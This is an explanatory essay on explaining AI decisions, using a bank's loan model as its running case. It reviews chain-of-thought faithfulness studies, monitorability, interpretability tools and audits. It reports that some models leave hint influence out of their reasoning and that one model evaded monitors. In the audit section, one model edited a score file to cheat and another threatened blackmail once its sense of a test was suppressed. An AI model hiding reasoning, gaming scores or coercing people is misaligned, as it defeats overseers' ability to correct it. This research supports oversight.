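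The chain of thought is more closely connected to the decision, because each word in it becomes part of the input for the words that follow and so can affect the answer. But the model also does a lot of calculation to produce each word, none of which appears in the text. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, use a distinction from Emmons and colleagues (2025) between two roles for the text. In rationalisation, the model's calculations have already settled the answer, and the text only justifies it. In computation, the model cannot reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps, much as most people need paper for long multiplication.

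Researchers can test which role the text plays by altering it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues truncated or paraphrased Claude models' chains of thought, or inserted mistakes into them, and checked whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a related test of whether a model's later text follows an inserted error. Such tests show whether the answer depended on the written steps, but they cannot show that the steps mention everything that influenced it, such as the applicant's postcode.

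### The hint experiment

To find out whether a chain of thought leaves out a cause, researchers plant one themselves. Young's version works as follows:

1. Give the model a question with four possible answers and record which one it chooses.
2. Pick one of the three wrong answers at random, and ask the question again with a hint that points to it.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
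4. In those cases, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple share:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question without a hint and C with one. If its reasoning presents C as the result of careful chemistry alone, it leaves out the hint, which is the only thing the researcher changed.

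Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models prompts containing cues that could bias their answers, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models followed these cues without mentioning them. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought, and one comparison found that these models report what influenced their answers substantially more faithfully than other models do.

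In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so an officer should not assume that a longer explanation is more complete. Anthropic also studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. When this training made models use hints more often, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

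Young then ran the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models changed their answers to match the hint 10,276 times, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often. The rate also varied widely with the type of hint and the method used to judge the reasoning, as the table shows.

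| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, with one language model as judge | Acknowledged, with a keyword search and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
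| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most on the professor hint. The keyword search accepted any reference to an expert's opinion, while the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then claims to reach the same answer independently could therefore pass the keyword search and fail with the judge. Such differences in method also make studies hard to compare. Young recorded 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. But Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies, so the higher figure is not good evidence that models have become more faithful.

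If a bank uses the same model for appeals and the file still contains the first refusal, that refusal alone may sway the second recommendation. Given the low rate at which models acknowledge earlier answers, the chain of thought will often omit this influence. The bank should remove the first decision from the file before it runs the model again.

Reasons taken from the model's final answer would probably be even less complete. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a refusal letter based on the final answer could omit a factor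 that the bank would have found in the chain of thought.

Almost all of this evidence comes from hints that point to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, experiments with misleading hints may overstate how often a chain of thought mentions what influenced a correct answer.

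### When the task needs the written steps

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. Emmons and colleagues argued that a harder hint should show up in the model's text, because the model has to work it out there, but they tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Dhoot's group used only questions that each model could usually answer correctly, so that it had less reason to use the hint.

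Their simple hint was a data tag containing a wrong answer. A hard hint gave the wrong answer as a sum. In one example, the model has to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the total is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to answer C. For each kind of hint, they calculated

unfaithfulness = share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it − share where it picks that answer with no hint

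With the simple hint, every model scored above zero, from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With the hard hints, GPT-5.5 scored 5 and most other models scored close to zero. The clearest exception was an open-weight Qwen model, which scored 17 on a different kind of hard hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed hard hints fairly often, but its chain of thought almost always showed the sum.

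This is encouraging, though Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether the models were unable to solve the hard hints silently or were just less likely to follow a hint once they had written it out. Models also often wrote out hints that they could have solved silently, so further training could remove this habit. Which hints are hard also depends on the model. Most models needed to write out the multiplication of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed to. A bank therefore cannot assume that a result for one model holds for another.

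If a model has to add up twelve months of irregular income to recommend a loan, the sums will probably appear in its chain of thought, where the loan officer can check them. But a bias against a district could influence the same recommendation without appearing in the text, as a simple hint can, because it requires no calculation. The chain of thought may therefore be least dependable for detecting discrimination, where a regulator would most like to rely on it.

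Training can also change how a model writes about a hint. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes its intermediate stages. After the model had learned to imitate sample answers, it often worked out the right answer, noted that the tag gave a different one, and wrote that it would go with the tag. The next stage taught it to favour some answers over others. It then followed fewer hints, but when it did, it tended to argue for the hinted answer and present it as its own conclusion. It failed to acknowledge 57% of the hints it followed, up from 43%. The officer would find the later version's reasoning more professional, but she would learn less from it about what caused the answer.

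### What a model reports about its own state

People can also ask a language model how confident it is, or whether it took the applicant's ethnicity into account. Some of its answers contain real information. Young cites research by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly, but this doesn't show that they can report what influenced an answer.

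The bank can check the model's stated confidence against repayment records. If the model gave many borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, about 90% of them should have repaid. But the bank cannot use those records to check the model's statement "I did not consider her ethnicity." To test that, it has to run the model again with her name and any other signs of ethnicity changed. It might eventually also be able to compare the statement with the model's internal activity.

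If the model writes that it was reluctant to refuse her, the bank cannot confirm this from later outcomes or by changing the file. It should give the remark no weight, however sincere it sounds.

### Keeping the text informative

Reasoning text can be useful even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because the text can help a monitor spot misconduct without describing everything that produced an answer.

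*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several laboratories, argues that reading this text is a valuable opportunity for AI safety but "not a panacea". The paper's lead author gives two reasons for optimism. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, points out that current models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and struggle to leave information out even when told to. He also warns of four threats:

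- The text may drift away from readable English.
- Developers may train models on the text directly.
- Training on other outputs may change the text indirectly.
- New designs may move the reasoning out of text altogether.

Developers have the most control over direct training of the chain of thought. Suppose an automated grader reads the chain of thought during reinforcement learning and lowers the score whenever the text counts an applicant's district against her. The model may learn to ignore the district or only to avoid mentioning it, and the grader would reward both. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* says that reading a model's reasoning works only if training puts no pressure on that reasoning.

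OpenAI's stated practice follows from this. Its training guidelines, published in late September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But OpenAI disclosed in a 2026 post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, that graders had accidentally seen chains of thought in some training runs. It concluded that these incidents were not very worrying in themselves, though enough pressure from such grading would probably make chains of thought less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

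Other changes may still make the text less informative. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully at the scale it was then using. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model as of September 2026, states that monitorability had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, although it broke safety restrictions less often overall.

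The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which calls the decrease "substantial". According to a summary of *An Alien Mind*, an essay from the same month by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring chains of thought is becoming steadily less effective. OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as a core goal, but its safety overview says developers also need ways to audit models without relying on their chains of thought.

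Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were also concerned about Astra's use of looped transformers, which can run text through the same layers several times before producing a word. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Their concern fits the results of Dhoot and colleagues, because a model that can do more calculation per word needs to write down fewer of its intermediate steps. A hint that is hard for today's models could be simple for such a model.

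A bank that buys a language model should therefore ask for results on the exact version it will use. In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that it measures monitorability during training and before deployment. It has also published test data and code for other developers to use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an outside assessor, Apollo Research, will examine whether reasoning behind attempts to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable. This work is mainly about catching serious misbehaviour. A model could do well on it and still leave a postcode out of its reasons for refusing a loan, so the bank would have to run its own hint experiment. The bank could add a note to some files saying that a branch manager favours refusal, and count how often the note changes the recommendation without appearing in the model's stated reasons.

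### A lead for investigators

If a chain of thought describes an applicant as a bad risk because of her district, an investigator has good reason to test the model for bias. The investigator learns much less from a chain of thought that doesn't mention the district.

She is more likely to find the problem if she reads many cases. Suppose the district affects ten recommendations, and each chain of thought has a 35.5% chance of mentioning it, the rate Young found for earlier answers. She would probably miss the problem in any one case, but if the omissions are independent, the chance of missing it in all ten is 0.645¹⁰, or about 1.2%. Reading more cases wouldn't help if the model never mentioned the district, so she should also change the district in some files and compare the recommendations.

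The bank can make her work easier. OpenAI found that asking follow-up questions and reading the chains of thought behind the replies improved monitoring. It also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one reasoning briefly and is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run.

### A reason for the applicant

The applicant needs the reasons for her own refusal, and an explanation that would expose a fault somewhere in ten cases may still be wrong about hers. The bank should treat the model's explanation as a draft and test it before sending it. The bank has to repeat each test because a language model can give different recommendations for the same file on different runs.

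Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank's language model recommends refusing an applicant in 45 of 50 runs and gives her debts as the reason. When the bank lowers the debts in her file, the model recommends refusal in 12 of 50 runs, so debt did matter. When the bank restores her real debts and changes her postcode, the model recommends refusal in 20. The stated reason was true but left out another important cause. The bank would have to investigate the effect of the postcode before it could defend or explain the refusal.

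Ehsan and Riedl defend a more relaxed standard for some uses, arguing that an explanation produced without looking inside the model can still help people act. For instance, someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can break her question into smaller ones whose answers she can check. This helps her decide whether to trust the original answer without knowing what caused it. A refusal letter has to meet a stricter standard because the law requires the bank's actual reasons.

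The bank could also leave less of the decision to the language model. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code, which an ordinary program runs to get the answer. Similarly, the bank could have the model extract income, debts and repayment history from the applicant's documents, then use a scorecard to decide. The letter would give the scorecard's reasons, and the applicant could compare the extracted facts with her own papers. This does not work for open-ended judgements that nobody can write down as a program. Somebody would also have to check for facts the model missed, such as the newcomer's repaid loans abroad.

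## Judge what developers can explain from a model's internals

If a language model writes "I did not consider her ethnicity", the bank can test this by changing the applicant's name and running the model again, but that tests only the signs of ethnicity that somebody thought to change. A developer with access to the model's internals could instead look for activity that represents her ethnicity, suppress it, and see whether the recommendation changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal components and activity, are trying to make such checks possible. They have explained a few small pieces of behaviour well, but these mostly involve sums, simple facts and staged tests.

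### Finding concepts in the activity

When a model reads text, each unit in each layer outputs a number called its activation. The activations change with each input while the weights stay the same, so a researcher who wants to know what the model took from one applicant's file has to look at the activations. Reading them unit by unit rarely works, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units in overlapping patterns. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern that stands for one recognisable thing, though Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) admit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the notion is still fuzzy.

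To separate the overlapping patterns, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe how the training minimises

squared error in rebuilding the activations + α × total strength of the features used

where a larger α makes the autoencoder use fewer features. Suppose, to invent a very small case, that a layer has only two units and their activations are 3 and 4. The autoencoder has three features available: "debt" is the pattern (1, 0), "employment" is (0, 1), and "foreign country" is (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 × debt + 4 × employment, with a total strength of 7, or as 5 × foreign country, with a total strength of 5. The second option costs less, so training favours it, and the researcher concludes that the text was about a foreign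 country.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that few concepts are active at once. If the text was really about debt and employment, the autoencoder would be wrong even though it had rebuilt the activations perfectly.

The autoencoder only numbers its features, so they need labels. Usually another AI model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and suggests one. Tatsat and Shater also looked for a feature's meaning in the model's own output. Using Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features, they amplified one feature at a time and prompted the model to define the word "X". With feature 471 amplified, it wrote about the credit or financial risk of an organisation or person. Both methods produce guesses about what a feature means, which can be wrong for texts nobody has tried.

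### Tracing a circuit and testing it

A list of active features does not show what each one does, so researchers look for circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out part of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues studied circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, by tracing them in a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains that the replacement model swaps some of the original's components for more readable ones trained to approximate them. The one they built had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features strengthened which others, removed the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand.

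The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on that model. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". According to the graph, "Dallas" features had activated "Texas" features, which then helped produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had accompanied the answer without causing it, the swap should have made no difference. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

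### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95, and the graph showed two paths working in parallel.

| | Path for rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the features detect in the inputs | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 |
| What they contribute to the answer | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

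The first path gives only a rough estimate of about 92, and the second gives only the last digit, 5. Together they point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the graph contained no such procedure. The model might have used a different method in this longer conversation, so the researchers traced the answer there too and found the same features.

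They suggest that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions, whatever the method. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the addition result with well-documented cases in which people give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes.

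Checking the sum would not have exposed the false account, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. Similarly, a loan officer who checks that a model's reason for a refusal is sensible still can't tell whether that reason led to the refusal.

The evidence for the last-digit path is fairly strong. The researchers recorded how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that does not look like a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the last-digit path.

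It is much less clear how far the method extends. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The replacement model also leaves gaps, which they mark in the graphs but cannot interpret. They do not explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a text to another. In their example about opposites, a crucial step ran through attention, so they could not see it. A model that reads a loan application has to connect facts from different pages, so a similar gap could hide an important cause of its decision.

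Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it. They call this method the "Clock" algorithm. The two accounts may overlap, since a helix can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. Still, a bank could not assume that a circuit found in one model also exists in the model it uses.

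### Words the model does not write

In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper way to look inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns the activations at one layer into a list of words:

1. Over 1,000 sample texts, calculate how a small change in that layer's activations would affect the model's final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points.
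2. Average these effects into a single matrix, J.
3. Multiply the activations from a new text by J, and apply the model's usual last step for scoring words.
4. Read the words with the highest scores.

In symbols, scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)), where h is the list of activations, norm rescales the product J × h, W converts the rescaled product into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result lists the words that these activations make the model more likely to write, now or later, even if it never writes them.

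Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes several tests of whether these patterns affect the model's answers. In one, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" on four prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language, continent and currency.

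Gurnee and colleagues compare this shared store of concepts to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes some of the brain's information available for speech and reasoning. Their experiments support the narrower claim that some internal patterns linked to words help cause the model's later answers. Anthropic says the experiments do not show whether its models have experiences.

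They also do not show that everything important passes through these patterns. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the patterns almost eliminated multi-step reasoning, but the model classified the sentiment of a text about as well as before.

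Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens may miss well-practised behaviour, which is a problem for a bank that wants to detect bias. A model trained on many thousands of past loan decisions might mark down applicants from one district so automatically that the lens misses it. The investigator would then see nothing suspicious in the list of words, though the district was still affecting recommendations.

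The list can also be hard to interpret. Each entry is a single token (a word or part of one), so a longer idea may appear in pieces or not at all, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. Even a readable list does not show how its words relate. If it contains "foreign", "repaid" and "risk" while the model processes the newcomer's file, the model might be treating her repaid foreign loans as evidence of low risk, or rating her as risky because the loans were foreign.

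### What developers have found in audits

Anthropic used the lens while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one scenario, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" as it decided on the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an aim to make the figures look plausible. Anyone who read the edited file could have discovered the cheating, so the lens mainly added evidence about the purpose of the edit.

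In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and found out that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. This finding is more important, because the developer would otherwise have trusted the good behaviour too much. If a model behaves better when its internal activity marks a situation as staged, the bank's own tests may also make it look better behaved with invented applications than it would with real ones.

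Developers also practise on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic examined one that wrote subtly sabotaged code. When the model answered ordinary requests and its output looked unremarkable, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the response. It showed no such words in an unmodified model. In a second model, trained to exploit biases in the system that had scored its answers during training, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

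These are useful demonstrations, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with the trained models. An auditor who does not know must decide which of thousands of readouts deserve attention, so false alarms matter a great deal. In a hypothetical example, a bias affects 100 of a bank's 10,000 recommendations, and a readout flags 90% of these but also 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 affected recommendations and 495 unaffected ones, so only about 15% of the flags would be right. The bank could still use the flags to choose files for a closer look, but could not cite them in refusal letters.

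### Whether the programme can succeed

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. According to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that developers should put less money into mechanistic interpretability and plan as though it will fail.

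They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following each molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while people want an explanation they can hold in their heads. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, nobody would have needed so large a model. A short account would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

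This is a convincing argument against explaining a whole model, but an explanation of one output can be much shorter. The two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to reach 95 fit in a small table, while the whole model would not. A refused applicant likewise needs the reasons for one refusal. The point about rare cases still holds for developers who want to know that a model is safe, because knowing how it adds 36 and 59 helps little in predicting how it will treat an unusual file.

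Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2021 study, researchers thought they had found what one neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. They also count the failures of heatmaps against the programme, which is less fair because heatmaps are not meant to explain how the components work.

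The J-lens came a year after the essay and has a better record so far. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the external commentary that he reproduced the core findings on an open-weight Qwen model. But he says the J-lens finds the variables a model stores, such as "spider", rather than the procedure that computes them. In this respect it is similar to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which studies patterns across many neurons instead of individual circuits. Its success is a reason to look inside models, but it does not show that anyone will be able to reverse-engineer one.

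People worried about deception have another reason to examine a model's internals. A deceptive model could write whatever its overseers wanted to read, but disguising its internal activity seems harder. Some conclude that only interpretability could reliably expose deception. Interpretability tools also miss things, though, because features overlap, the readable version of a model's internals never matches the original exactly, and nobody has a complete list of what to look for. Finding no sign of deception therefore doesn't show that a model isn't deceptive.

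An imperfect internal check can still help if it makes different mistakes from other tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 50%. If the misses are independent, 15% would pass both. If both tend to miss the same models, the internal check adds much less.

Nanda has similarly modest expectations for the J-lens. He would like to use it when auditing Gemini, mainly to suggest explanations that auditors had not considered. He expects many false positives, does not expect it to reliably flag everything important, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation. He says hardly any existing interpretability technique does better. Gurnee and colleagues agree that their lens is not enough on its own to monitor a model. Neither side claims that such tools can currently certify a model as safe, so the practical disagreement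 is about how much to spend on them.

### A test case from banking

Tatsat and Shater work in quantitative analytics at Barclays. In 2026, the trade publication Risk.net published their article on the subject under the same title as their 2025 paper. In the 2025 paper, they describe their work as the first of its kind in finance as far as they know, though *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services* appeared in 2024. They say that banks have not yet widely adopted these methods.

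One of their experiments used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They gave it sentences such as "When interest rates rise, bond prices generally tend to", where the right next word is "fall". They then used a technique called patching, which replaced activations from a run on a corrupted prompt with those from a run on the correct one, and measured how much each replacement favoured the right word. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Several heads in layers 8 and 10 strongly supported the right words, while some in layer 9 worked against them. A developer might use this to decide where to investigate further, but could not give an applicant "head 5 in layer 8" as the reason for a decision.

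In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater amplified feature 471, the one for credit risk, while Gemma-2B sorted financial statements into five categories from very positive to very negative. The number of very positive statements it labelled correctly rose from 654 to 953. This shows that the feature, or something entangled with it, affects the model's judgement. However, they compared the results with the unaltered model's, not with those from a better-worded prompt, which would be easier for a bank to try. Amplifying features would also let a bank shift a model's assessments without changing its instructions, so an examiner would need to know about any such adjustment.

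In the experiment closest to our case, Tatsat and Shater looked for bias in text about loans. They wrote a few biased sentences, noted which features these activated, and calculated what share of a new text's active features belonged to that group. If the share was high enough, the system flagged the text.

| What the text says | Share of bias-related features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single mother with irregular income is a high-risk borrower | 40.5% | Flagged |
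| Men in this age group repay more responsibly than women | 39.5% | Flagged |
| The lender refused because female entrepreneurs often default | 36.4% | Flagged |
| The applicant has a stable job and a good credit score | 28.3% | Not flagged |
| The lender considered income and the debt-to-income ratio | 25.0% | Not flagged |

Five sentences are too few to show how often the flag would be wrong on real files. A quarter of the active features in the last sentence also count as bias-related, which suggests that many of them respond to lending in general. The larger problem is that the system checks a text's language rather than what caused the decision. A careful reader would object to all three flagged sentences without its help. If the applicant's postcode had lowered her chances, the file might contain nothing to flag.

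Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that identifying a neuron or attention head does not always show exactly how a factor such as a credit score influenced the final decision. They recommend combining these methods with others that treat the model as a closed box, which would include changing the file and running the model again.

### What the applicant could learn

A bank can test most reasons in a refusal letter by changing the applicant's file, without looking inside the model. Internal methods could help when the cause is an inference that the file doesn't state as a single fact. For example, a model might infer that an applicant recently arrived from abroad from her short credit history, her surname and the name of her university. Changing only one of these might not remove the inference.

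Suppose the developer finds a feature that seems to represent recent arrival from abroad. It should first check that the feature does not also respond to other things, such as foreign holidays. Then it can suppress the feature and run the model on her file many times. If recommendations to refuse fall from 45 in 50 runs to 18, the inference probably influenced the result. The developer should also suppress some unrelated features by the same amount. If that reduces refusals just as much, the original drop may only show that interference disrupts the model. These figures are invented, and none of the Barclays experiments tests an explanation this thoroughly.

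If the result held up, the bank could write, "Our system inferred that you had recently moved from abroad, and this counted against you." The applicant could respond by sending her foreign repayment records. Colorado's August draft would have required a company to disclose an inference it had relied on, so a bank may one day need this kind of evidence to comply with the law. The bank would also have to determine whether it could lawfully use such an inference, especially if the feature correlated with ethnicity.

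Only someone with access to the model's weights and activations can do any of this, so the bank would need an open-weight model or help from the developer. The calculation need not take much computing power. Nanda found that the J-lens worked well with only ten short prompts. Anthropic has also released code for it. Most of the work would be checking what the features mean and repeating the tests whenever the model changed.

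The applicant would learn much less from a negative result. If the developer suppressed every feature it had linked to ethnicity and the refusals continued at the same rate, the model might still represent her ethnicity in some other pattern. The bank could report which tests it had run, but it could not promise her on that basis that her ethnicity had played no part.

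## Decide what researchers must explain and what they must open to others

A research team that trains a credit model and only publishes its findings does not refuse anyone a loan, so it does not owe applicants an explanation. But the claim that explanations are a precondition for responsible AI covers developing systems as well as using them, and other people still have to decide whether to believe the team's results and whether its work is safe. They often need a way to check a result, or access to the system, more than they need an explanation.

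### Results that people can check without knowing how a model found them

Suppose an AI system gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, whether the system calculated it, guessed it or copied it from a textbook. Some mathematical proofs can now also be checked without knowing who or what wrote them. Someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps.

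On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean version and about 216 do not.

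The next day OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error in a proof. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error, but Lean would normally catch it because the faulty step would not follow from the one before it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI had the model formalise the results it announced in August, when there were only ten. Readers depend on specialists to check the October results that have no Lean version. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already described the correctness of such proofs as "hard to establish without expert review". These specialists need a proof they can follow much more than an account of how the model produced it.

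Lean checks only the theorem that somebody entered. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included the number 1, the program could accept a proof that does not apply to primes as mathematicians understand them. A person therefore has to read the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, describes the problem only as apparently solved and wants mathematicians to examine the proof.

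Checking a proof is also different from understanding the ideas that make it work, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out. Mathematicians who know only that a theorem is true can use it, but they may not be able to apply its method elsewhere. That is a loss to mathematics, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to doubt the theorem.

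OpenAI also said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Checking the theorems in Lean provides no evidence for this claim, because it is about the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem, although its independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended disclosing such details. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. The advisory group wants laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, according to Exame. Engadget describes the group as having confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*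 says the group has not endorsed them.

### Fields without a proof checker

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. Suppose the research team's network predicts defaults unusually well, and the team concludes that irregular income causes people to default. The team can check the predictions on loans the network has never seen, but those tests cannot show that irregular income is the cause, because people with irregular incomes may also have smaller savings.

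The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning from such a model is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to what scientists want to understand. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can add to doctors' understanding because they already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease. Sullivan contrasts this with a network that classified people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Scientists had little evidence for a biological link between faces and sexual orientation, and the network could have relied on grooming or on how people posed. A faithful heatmap might show which parts of the photographs mattered, but not why those parts differed between groups.

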